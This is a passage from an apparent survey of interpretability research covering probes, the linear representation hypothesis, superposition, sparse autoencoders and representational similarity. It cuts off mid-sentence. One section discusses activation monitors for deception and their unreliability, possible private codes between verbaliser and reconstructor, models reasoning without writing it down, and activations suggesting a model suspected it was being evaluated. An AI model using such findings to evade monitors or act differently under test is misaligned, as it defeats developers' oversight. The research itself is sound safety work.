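*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that activations can't contain information about the random tags used in control tasks. Each tag depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so low selectivity may come from the layer as much as from the probe. The paper's probe, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, predicted random tags with 74.48 per cent accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test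 in the same paper suggested the opposite.

Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right, and high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The second inference depends on whether the control accounts for the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls around one such shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when an experimenter copies it into another run. Activations early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where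 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Voita and Titov proposed a different remedy in 2020, based on *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender can transmit the labels in batches, training the probe on the batches already sent and using its predictions to compress the next. A property that takes many examples to learn then requires more bits, even if the final probe is just as accurate.

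Garg's concern is what the input gives away. The *floor* is how well a simple description of the input predicts the property, and the *ceiling* is how well the full input does. The normalised score is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

In scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, a probe for one statistical property of genes had an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered 57 and 52 per cent of the available gap. Garg also rechecked a well-known finding that Llama-2's activations predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places around the world, counts of short letter sequences in the names already gave an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the published probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of what remained. For places within New York City, the same kind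 of counts gave 0.33, and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, at best slightly higher.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from the list of previous moves, without showing it the board.

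Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the nonlinear probes had an error rate of 26.2 per cent on an untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one. Linear probes did poorly, so anyone who required a linear decoder would have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

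In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes were over 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives similar figures, with accuracy rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in later ones.

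The reason is the same as in the two-number example. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m\,t.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. But on Black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe restricted to those turns could also decode the colours.

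Whether the board counted as linearly represented therefore depended on the choice of labels, even though the activations were the same. A good reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" is that the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, and the rules are otherwise the same for both colours. But this reason comes from the network's task and can't be derived from a probe's score.

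Garg's floor for colours was the 0.80 accuracy of a decoder that was given who had placed each disc but ignored every flip. The linear probe for colours scored 0.74, which is achievable without any information about flips. For "mine" and "yours", by contrast, the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. Garg's nonlinear probe for colours closed 45 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, reaching about 0.89, well below the 98.3 per cent of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. The meaning of "nonlinearly decodable" can therefore vary considerably with the probe.

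### The exclusive-or of unrelated properties

The *exclusive-or* of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. Disc colour in Othello is an exclusive-or, since a disc is black when exactly one of "it belongs to the player to move" and "White is to move" is true. Linear probes couldn't decode colour from a network trained on Othello, but in large language models they can sometimes decode exclusive-ors that have no apparent use.

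One test used statements about which country a city is in, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada". Half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:", and half of all the statements contained the word "not". A linear probe on the layer 14 activation of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop predicted with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. A language model has no obvious use for this information.

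A linear rule can get 75 per cent on an exclusive-or task by treating it as ordinary "or", which is right for three of the four combinations. When the experimenter shuffled the network's weights, destroying what it had learned but keeping the overall range of values, the probe did no better than 75 per cent. So the result depends on something training produces, and a large random network wouldn't show it.

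Nobody has established what that something is. The network may compute one property slightly differently when the other is present, for example because an attention head that carries information about both must divide its attention between them. A probe could decode the exclusive-or from even a small difference, as long as it was systematic. Alternatively, early layers may compute many combinations of properties that later layers might need. A probe would score equally well whether the exclusive-or was a side effect, as in the first explanation, or an intermediate result, as in the second.

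The exclusive-or did take up less of the activations' variance than "not" and "Alice". Those two appeared along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth. That fits the side-effect explanation better, though Lampinen and colleagues' results give reason not to judge a property's importance by its share of the variance.

If these results held for every combination of properties, a layer with $N$ linearly decodable properties would have about $2^N$ once their exclusive-ors were included. Probes would also become less reliable outside their training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth on statements that never mention geography. In that dataset, "true" and "exactly one of true and geographical" always have the same value, so the probe may rely on both. On geographical statements, the two properties have opposite values.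 If the directions for both properties were equally strong, they would cancel and the probe would perform at chance.

Real probes usually generalise better than this. In the same model, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, although one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it. If the simple properties have stronger directions than the exclusive-ors, that would explain why probes often generalise.

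### Information that the network doesn't use

A more general objection is that decodable information may make no difference to what the network does. For example, the hidden layer of the two-unit adding network copies the two inputs, and the output is their sum. A probe with weights (1, −1) decodes the difference between the inputs perfectly. Changing the hidden activation from (1, 1) to (4, −2) raises the decoded difference from 0 to 6 but leaves the output at 2.

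In *Probing via Prompting*, the probe correctly predicted 74.48 per cent of the random tags, although they were invented for the experiment and the language model had no use for them. The model does use the identity of each word, and the probe only had to learn which tag went with which word. Information that a network uses in one form can therefore make many other properties decodable. Even with the untrained Othello network, nonlinear probes classified about 74 per cent of the squares correctly.

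To show that a network uses a property, researchers must change the activations and observe the effect. Nanda and colleagues added "mine", "yours" or "empty" directions to Othello-GPT's residual stream, which changed the moves it predicted as legal. For similar reasons, the philosopher Harding treats information as only one of several conditions for representation.

Defenders of probes can reply that a probe used as a monitor doesn't need to meet the other conditions. If it reliably indicates that a model is about to deceive a user, a developer can intervene whether or not the model's later layers use the direction it reads. This is a good reason to use probes, but it changes the standard they have to meet. Their readings have to stay accurate in new situations and add to what the developer could learn from the text.

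Garg's results include a success and a failure by that standard. Truth probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97 per cent accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording was at chance. Other published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that saw only the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

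By the data-processing inequality, activations can't carry more information than the text about properties of the input. But they also depend on the weights, so they can carry information about the model itself, such as a secret it learned in training. In the formal framework of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this is the only kind of information that lets a monitor of activations outperform one that reads the transcript.

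### Decoders that produce text

Monitoring has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

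An ordinary probe predicts only the property its labels define. *LatentQA* instead trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a question and some placeholder tokens. The method rescales the target model's activation vectors to a consistent length and inserts them at the placeholders, and the oracle then answers the question in words.

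Such a decoder is far more flexible than a linear probe, so there is more reason to worry that the decoder itself supplies the answer. An oracle can answer fluently from its own knowledge or by guessing. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word in training and never wrote it in their outputs. The oracles' numerical statements of confidence did not usefully indicate whether their answers were correct. For free-text answers, the best indicator was agreement among twenty sampled answers. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

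Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A *verbaliser* turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

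where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The two models start by learning from summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which lets the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Further training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction quality only slightly. However, false statements were common. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records might name a source that wasn't in the passage. The explanations were more often right about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

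The best evidence for the method comes from checking its explanations against the training data and the model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had decided the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with replies still in the original language. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's residual stream. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

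The method's tests for unspoken beliefs are harder to interpret. Explanations of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being under evaluation more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the experimenters made the tests more realistic. This would be expected if the model suspected a test, but the verbaliser begins as a copy of the model it describes, so it might itself recognise an artificial scenario from the information in the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that its own experiments don't separate what the monitored model encodes from the verbaliser's prior knowledge.

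Another recent approach builds the decoder from the network's own computation. The *Jacobian lens* averages measurements of how small changes to a layer's activation affect what the network computes later, and uses the result as a linear map from activations to concepts. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Because the map is derived from how the network responds to changes in its activations, it is more closely tied to what the network uses than a probe fitted to a researcher's labels. The lens is still a single linear map for each layer, however, so it could miss a concept that the network encodes only as a product of two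 others, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT missed the colours of the discs.

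## Representation as a direction or shape in activation space

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. A successful probe may suggest, but does not establish, that the network stores the property along that direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks generally store properties this way. This is a stronger claim than that the properties can be decoded, because it concerns the composition of the whole activation vector, including the parts that no probe has tested.

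### An activation as a sum of directions

According to the hypothesis, a layer's activation on an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i .$$

Each $W_i$ is a fixed vector that gives the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the input, and $b$ is a constant. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the sum might contain a large multiple of a "dog" vector, a smaller multiple of a "grass" vector and almost nothing of a "car" vector. Only the sum is linear, and working out whether the photograph contains a dog can take many nonlinear layers.

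Every network satisfies the formula if the $W_i$ are the layer's own axes and the $f_i$ are the activations of its units, so what the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions, and each makes it a different claim. If any function of the input counts, the hypothesis is trivial. If only properties that people understand count, it leaves out those that networks discover before people do. Their preferred definition, a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron, is circular. A neuron is itself a direction, so a property that networks never store along a direction would not be a feature and could never be a counterexample.

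The main theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that the next layer begins by computing weighted sums, which can extract a feature stored along a direction. Features stored in other formats take more layers to extract. This is also the usual argument for linear probes.

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". How well this arithmetic works depends heavily on the test. GloVe, one set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and under 30 per cent in a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

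### Why a direction needs an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out an exact version for a language model's last layer. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, as gender does between "king" and "queen". Let $h(x)$ be the last activation and $g(y)$ the output weights for word $y$. Gender has a linear representation in the output weights if the difference for every such pair is a positive multiple of one vector $u$:

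$$g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king}) = \alpha u, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

The model's probabilities then satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, h(x)\cdot u ,$$

so $u$ serves as a linear probe for the gender of the next word.

Steering the model requires a second vector $v$. Adding $v$ to the activation should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely relative to English ones. If $t$ is the English-to-French vector, then $v\cdot u$ must be positive and $v\cdot t$ must be zero.

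Suppose an activation's feminine score is its dot product with $u = (1, 0)$, and its French score is its dot product with $t = (1, 1)$. Adding $u$ to the activation raises both scores by 1. Adding $v = (1, -1)$ raises the feminine score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged. The best vector for reading a concept is therefore, in general, different from the best vector for changing it.

An *inner product* is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example, but training gives no reason to prefer it. The output weights can compensate for any invertible linear map of the last layer's activations, so the angle between $u$ and $t$ can change from 45 degrees to almost any other angle without changing any output probability. A claim that two concepts are at right angles, or that their cosine similarity is 0.7,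 therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses an inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose one in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In the example, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

does this, since $u^\top M t = 0$. It also turns the reading vector into the steering vector, because $Mu = (1,-1) = v$. They prove that this holds in general, given enough independent concepts.

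To find $M$ for a real model, they assume that learning whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. Their assumptions still leave as many free numbers in $M$ as the layer has dimensions. They set all of these to 1, which makes $M$ the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output weights, and say they have no principle for this choice.

Park, Choe and Veitch found shared directions in LLaMA-2 for many concepts, including gender, translation and the relation between a country and its capital. The perpendicular angles between directions are weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the transformation Park, Choe and Veitch apply to the space can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The same criticism applies to *The Geometry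 of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One of their examples is a well-known experiment on refusal, in which researchers used one vector in two ways. The vector's length mattered when they added it to activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed the activations' component along it. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what "the refusal direction" is.

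Some linear properties don't depend on these choices. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem for models with identical output probabilities. Under certain conditions, such a property holds in all of those models or in none.

### Superposition

A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*. A small example places three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

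$$W_1 = (1, 0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the feature's direction with the activation. The table shows these dot products when each feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Activation | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
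| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the readings for the other two are −0.5 each. This is *interference*, and it does no harm here because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When two features are present, only their readings are positive, each at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, and the readings are the same as for an input with no features.

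The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If three features are each independently present in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.7 per cent of inputs, but this rises to 50 per cent if each feature is present half the time.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a formula for the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

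$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2} .$$

In the example, each feature gets $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$ of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. A feature perpendicular to all the others would get a full dimension.

Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

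Larger layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition would explain why so many units respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, for example, information about cars is spread across units that mainly detect dogs. However, the experimenters supplied the features in these small networks. The results show that superposition can arise in training, but not how much of a language model's activity has this form.

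### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer has more features than dimensions, neither its units nor its principal components can list them all. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the list from the activations alone. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, and its training minimises

$$\sum_{h}\Big[\,\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0\Big], \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh),$$

over many activations $h$. The matrix $E$ turns the activation into a long list $z$, and $D$ turns that list back into an approximate activation. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. The matching column of $D$ is its *dictionary element*, the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The term $\|z\|_0$ counts the latents that aren't zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. Because a count has no useful gradient, engineers use a smoother penalty or keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

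The method has found many latents that people can interpret. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known example, a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's size as well as on the network, so it should not be treated as the network's own list of features. Suppose a network stores coloured shapes by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors. A dictionary of six elements can reconstruct every activation with two active latents, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary of nine can have one element for each combination, such as "red circle", for a penalty of $\lambda$. Training the larger autoencoder therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network built them from six vectors. A large enough dictionary could have one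 element for every training example.

The penalty $\lambda$ matters just as much. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has eight evenly spaced unit vectors. If an activation is at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest vector, a single latent leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$, which is at most 0.146. A second latent can remove this error, but is worth using only if the error exceeds $\lambda$. The ideal solution with $\lambda = 0.2$ therefore uses one latent everywhere and cuts the circle into eight "features", while with $\lambda = 0.05$ it uses two latents in the gaps between neighbouring vectors.

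The autoencoder's dictionary may also change even if the network's function stays the same. Yao and colleagues point out that the squared error is unchanged only when the activations are rotated, reflected or shifted. If someone stretched a residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to preserve every output, an autoencoder trained on the new activations would weight its errors differently and could learn a different dictionary.

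### Autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how easily its latents can be explained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether explainability scores are evidence that the network has learned anything (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The dictionaries had 64 times as many elements as the stream had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once.

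Besides the trained models, they used versions from the start of training and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model looked at passages where a latent was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models.

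This is probably because many latents respond to a single word. Such latents are easy to explain, and a random network can produce them as long as each word has a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers contain more abstract features. In the random models, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

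High average scores are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has recovered features the network computes with. The result doesn't count against every latent. The Golden Gate Bridge latent has better support because changing it changed what the model wrote. High scores may also be especially easy to get on text. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones.

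### Days of the week

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to one or more numbers. A feature with several numbers is *reducible* if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, but a point on a circle isn't, because its horizontal position limits its vertical position.

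The sparsity penalty tends to spread a circle over many similar dictionary elements, so Engels and colleagues grouped elements that pointed in similar directions and examined each group. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, in order, and two others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by irreducibility.

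The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

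GPT-2 also had the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it. Even in a model that solves the problems, the circle may represent the starting day while other parts of the model do the addition. Feucht and others (2026) report that Llama solves problems of this kind with ordinary base-10 addition.

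Even if the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the space between them may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in October in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B.

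Researchers fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed. Later layers and the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Earlier experiments had found smooth changes, but they had moved activations in a late layer, close to the output.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations would fall between the days:

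- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
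- **Uncertainty.** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards towards the centre along one day's spoke. They did not move around the ring towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

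The uncertainty result is the most suggestive, because a spoke whose length reflects confidence closely resembles a feature direction with a strength. Seven such directions in one plane would fit the original hypothesis, with much superposition. Gupta and colleagues interpret the step-like response cautiously, because the output scores for weekday names account for much of it. They also note that days are discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

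### Onion codes

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a format that is further from the hypothesis than a circle. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which update a single activation vector as they read each item in a sequence, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. Networks of every size they tried, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units, repeated at least 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

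Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks that repeat a sequence store each position in its own subspace. They searched for subspaces that they could copy from one run to another so that the network would repeat the sequence with exactly the copied positions changed. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 units and 91 per cent of the time with 512, but never with 48 or 64. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols explained the networks with 256 units, but not the smallest ones.

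The smallest networks stored the symbols at all positions along the same directions, using a different scale for each position. In a simplified version with one dimension, a network could store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 3.72. Changing the middle digit to 5 means subtracting 0.2. The middle digit has no direction of its own, because all three digits share one, and a decoder has to remove the 3 before it can read the 7. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. When they swapped symbols by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position, the smallest networks gave the expected sequence 83 and 87 per cent of the time.

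An onion code can still be written as a sum of scaled vectors, but it breaks the assumption that a vector's scale gives the strength of one feature, because here the scale gives the position. In the largest networks, the same scaled edits worked 94 per cent of the time and edits to separate subspaces worked every time, so a successful intervention doesn't show that only one description of the format is correct. All of these networks are small, with an older design and little spare capacity, and onion codes may be rare in large transformers.

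### The argument against the strong feature hypothesis

Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating two versions of the linear representation hypothesis in 2024. In the weak version, networks represent some features as directions, while in the strong version they represent all the features they use that way. Smith drew this distinction while arguing against an even stronger view, the *strong feature hypothesis*, which adds that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand. If that were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe a network, and a safety team could search the list for anything dangerous.

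It is hard to say which features should have their own direction in activation space. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but so does "greyhound", and nothing determines whether a network should have one direction for each or build one from the other. Some directions might also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

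The deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Suppose a chess program stores a rule for how knights move. Something in the program must apply the rule, and if that required another stored rule, the chain would never end. So some parts of the program must behave correctly without a stored rule. A system can know how knights move by having such parts, with no internal state that stands for the rule.

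A system may also act on reasons or goals without representing them. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, may prefer a move because of thousands of positions it examined, without any single state representing why the move is better. Animals behave in ways that spread their genes, although most don't represent that aim. A language model could likewise pursue a goal that appears nowhere in a catalogue of its features.

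One reply to this criticism is that few researchers hold the full view, and that finding some dangerous features is useful even if no list is complete. Smith's argument is consistent with this, since it is directed at promises of completeness. Another reply is that the strong linear hypothesis could be true even if many of the directions meant nothing to people. Current methods can't easily tell whether this is the case or the hypothesis is false. A part of a network that has a clear function but doesn't work by manipulating directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. Defenders could still rescue it by widening the definition of a feature, as the reaction to circles showed.

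Wherever a network makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between yes and no. This is a good reason to expect directions at those points, but it doesn't apply to everything the network computes between them.

The regress argument seems to refute the claim that everything a network knows has its own direction. It has no bearing on the format of what a network represents explicitly, and it can't show how much of a given model's knowledge is tacit.

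### Directions, subspaces and manifolds in 2026

By the end of 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Lee and colleagues think circles and onion codes have refuted the strong version. They consider the weak version almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the "some" features it covers.

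They propose replacing both with narrower claims, each about one feature in one layer of one model on one dataset. Anyone making such a claim should also state whether it is about decoding the feature with a linear map, within a stated error, or about the network's use of the feature.

Researchers can use such claims to ask when directions appear. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others found that the relation between countries and their capitals was approximately linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not. Countries and their capitals occur together more often in training text. Researchers have not explained why experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, when the proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer.

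There is less disagreement about whether a feature can occupy several dimensions. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and they revise the sum to

$$h(x) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ can be a short list of numbers and $V_i$ gives the directions that span its subspace. Csordás and colleagues report that Olah, too, considers linearity more important to the hypothesis than having one dimension per feature.

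Researchers still disagree about *manifolds*, which are curves or curved surfaces inside these subspaces. The revised sum allows a feature to form a circle, but a researcher who fits a curve through a few known points chooses the points in between. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that these intermediate points have little meaning in the model. This may not be true of other manifolds, particularly those for continuous quantities.

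Sparse autoencoders can't show by themselves whether a network represents a concept as separate states or as a continuous manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can capture a manifold globally, with a compact group of elements that together span it, or locally, with many elements that each cover a small patch. Seven latents for the seven days of the week could therefore reflect seven separate states in the network, or patches of a continuous ring that the sparsity penalty divided.

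## Representation as a pattern of similarities

The weekdays form a circle because of how near their activations lie to one another. They would still form a circle if the seven points lay along different directions, or if the layer's units were reordered. Some researchers therefore define a layer's representation by how its activations relate to one another, rather than by their coordinates. On this definition, two layers represent a set of inputs in the same way if the same inputs have similar activations in both.

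Neuroscientists took up this approach because neurons in different brains are hard to match one to one. *Representational geometry* explains that they can instead compare two brains by tabulating how much each brain's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then correlating the two tables. The method also works for two networks of different widths, or for a network and a brain.

A pattern of similarities gives a standard for when two representations are the same, but not for what makes an activation a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the engineering sense of the word, which even an untrained layer satisfies.

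### Scoring the match between two layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the most widely used score, centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and subtracts each layer's average activation from all its activations. If the columns of $H$ are the results for one layer, its centred similarity matrix is $K = H^\top H$. With $L$ as the corresponding matrix for the other layer,

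$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer with two ReLU units has activations of (3, 2) for a dog, (3, 0) for a wolf and (0, 1) for a car. The average is (2, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). A second network has a layer with only one unit, which produces 3 for the dog and the wolf and 0 for the car. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves 1, 1 and −2. The matrices are

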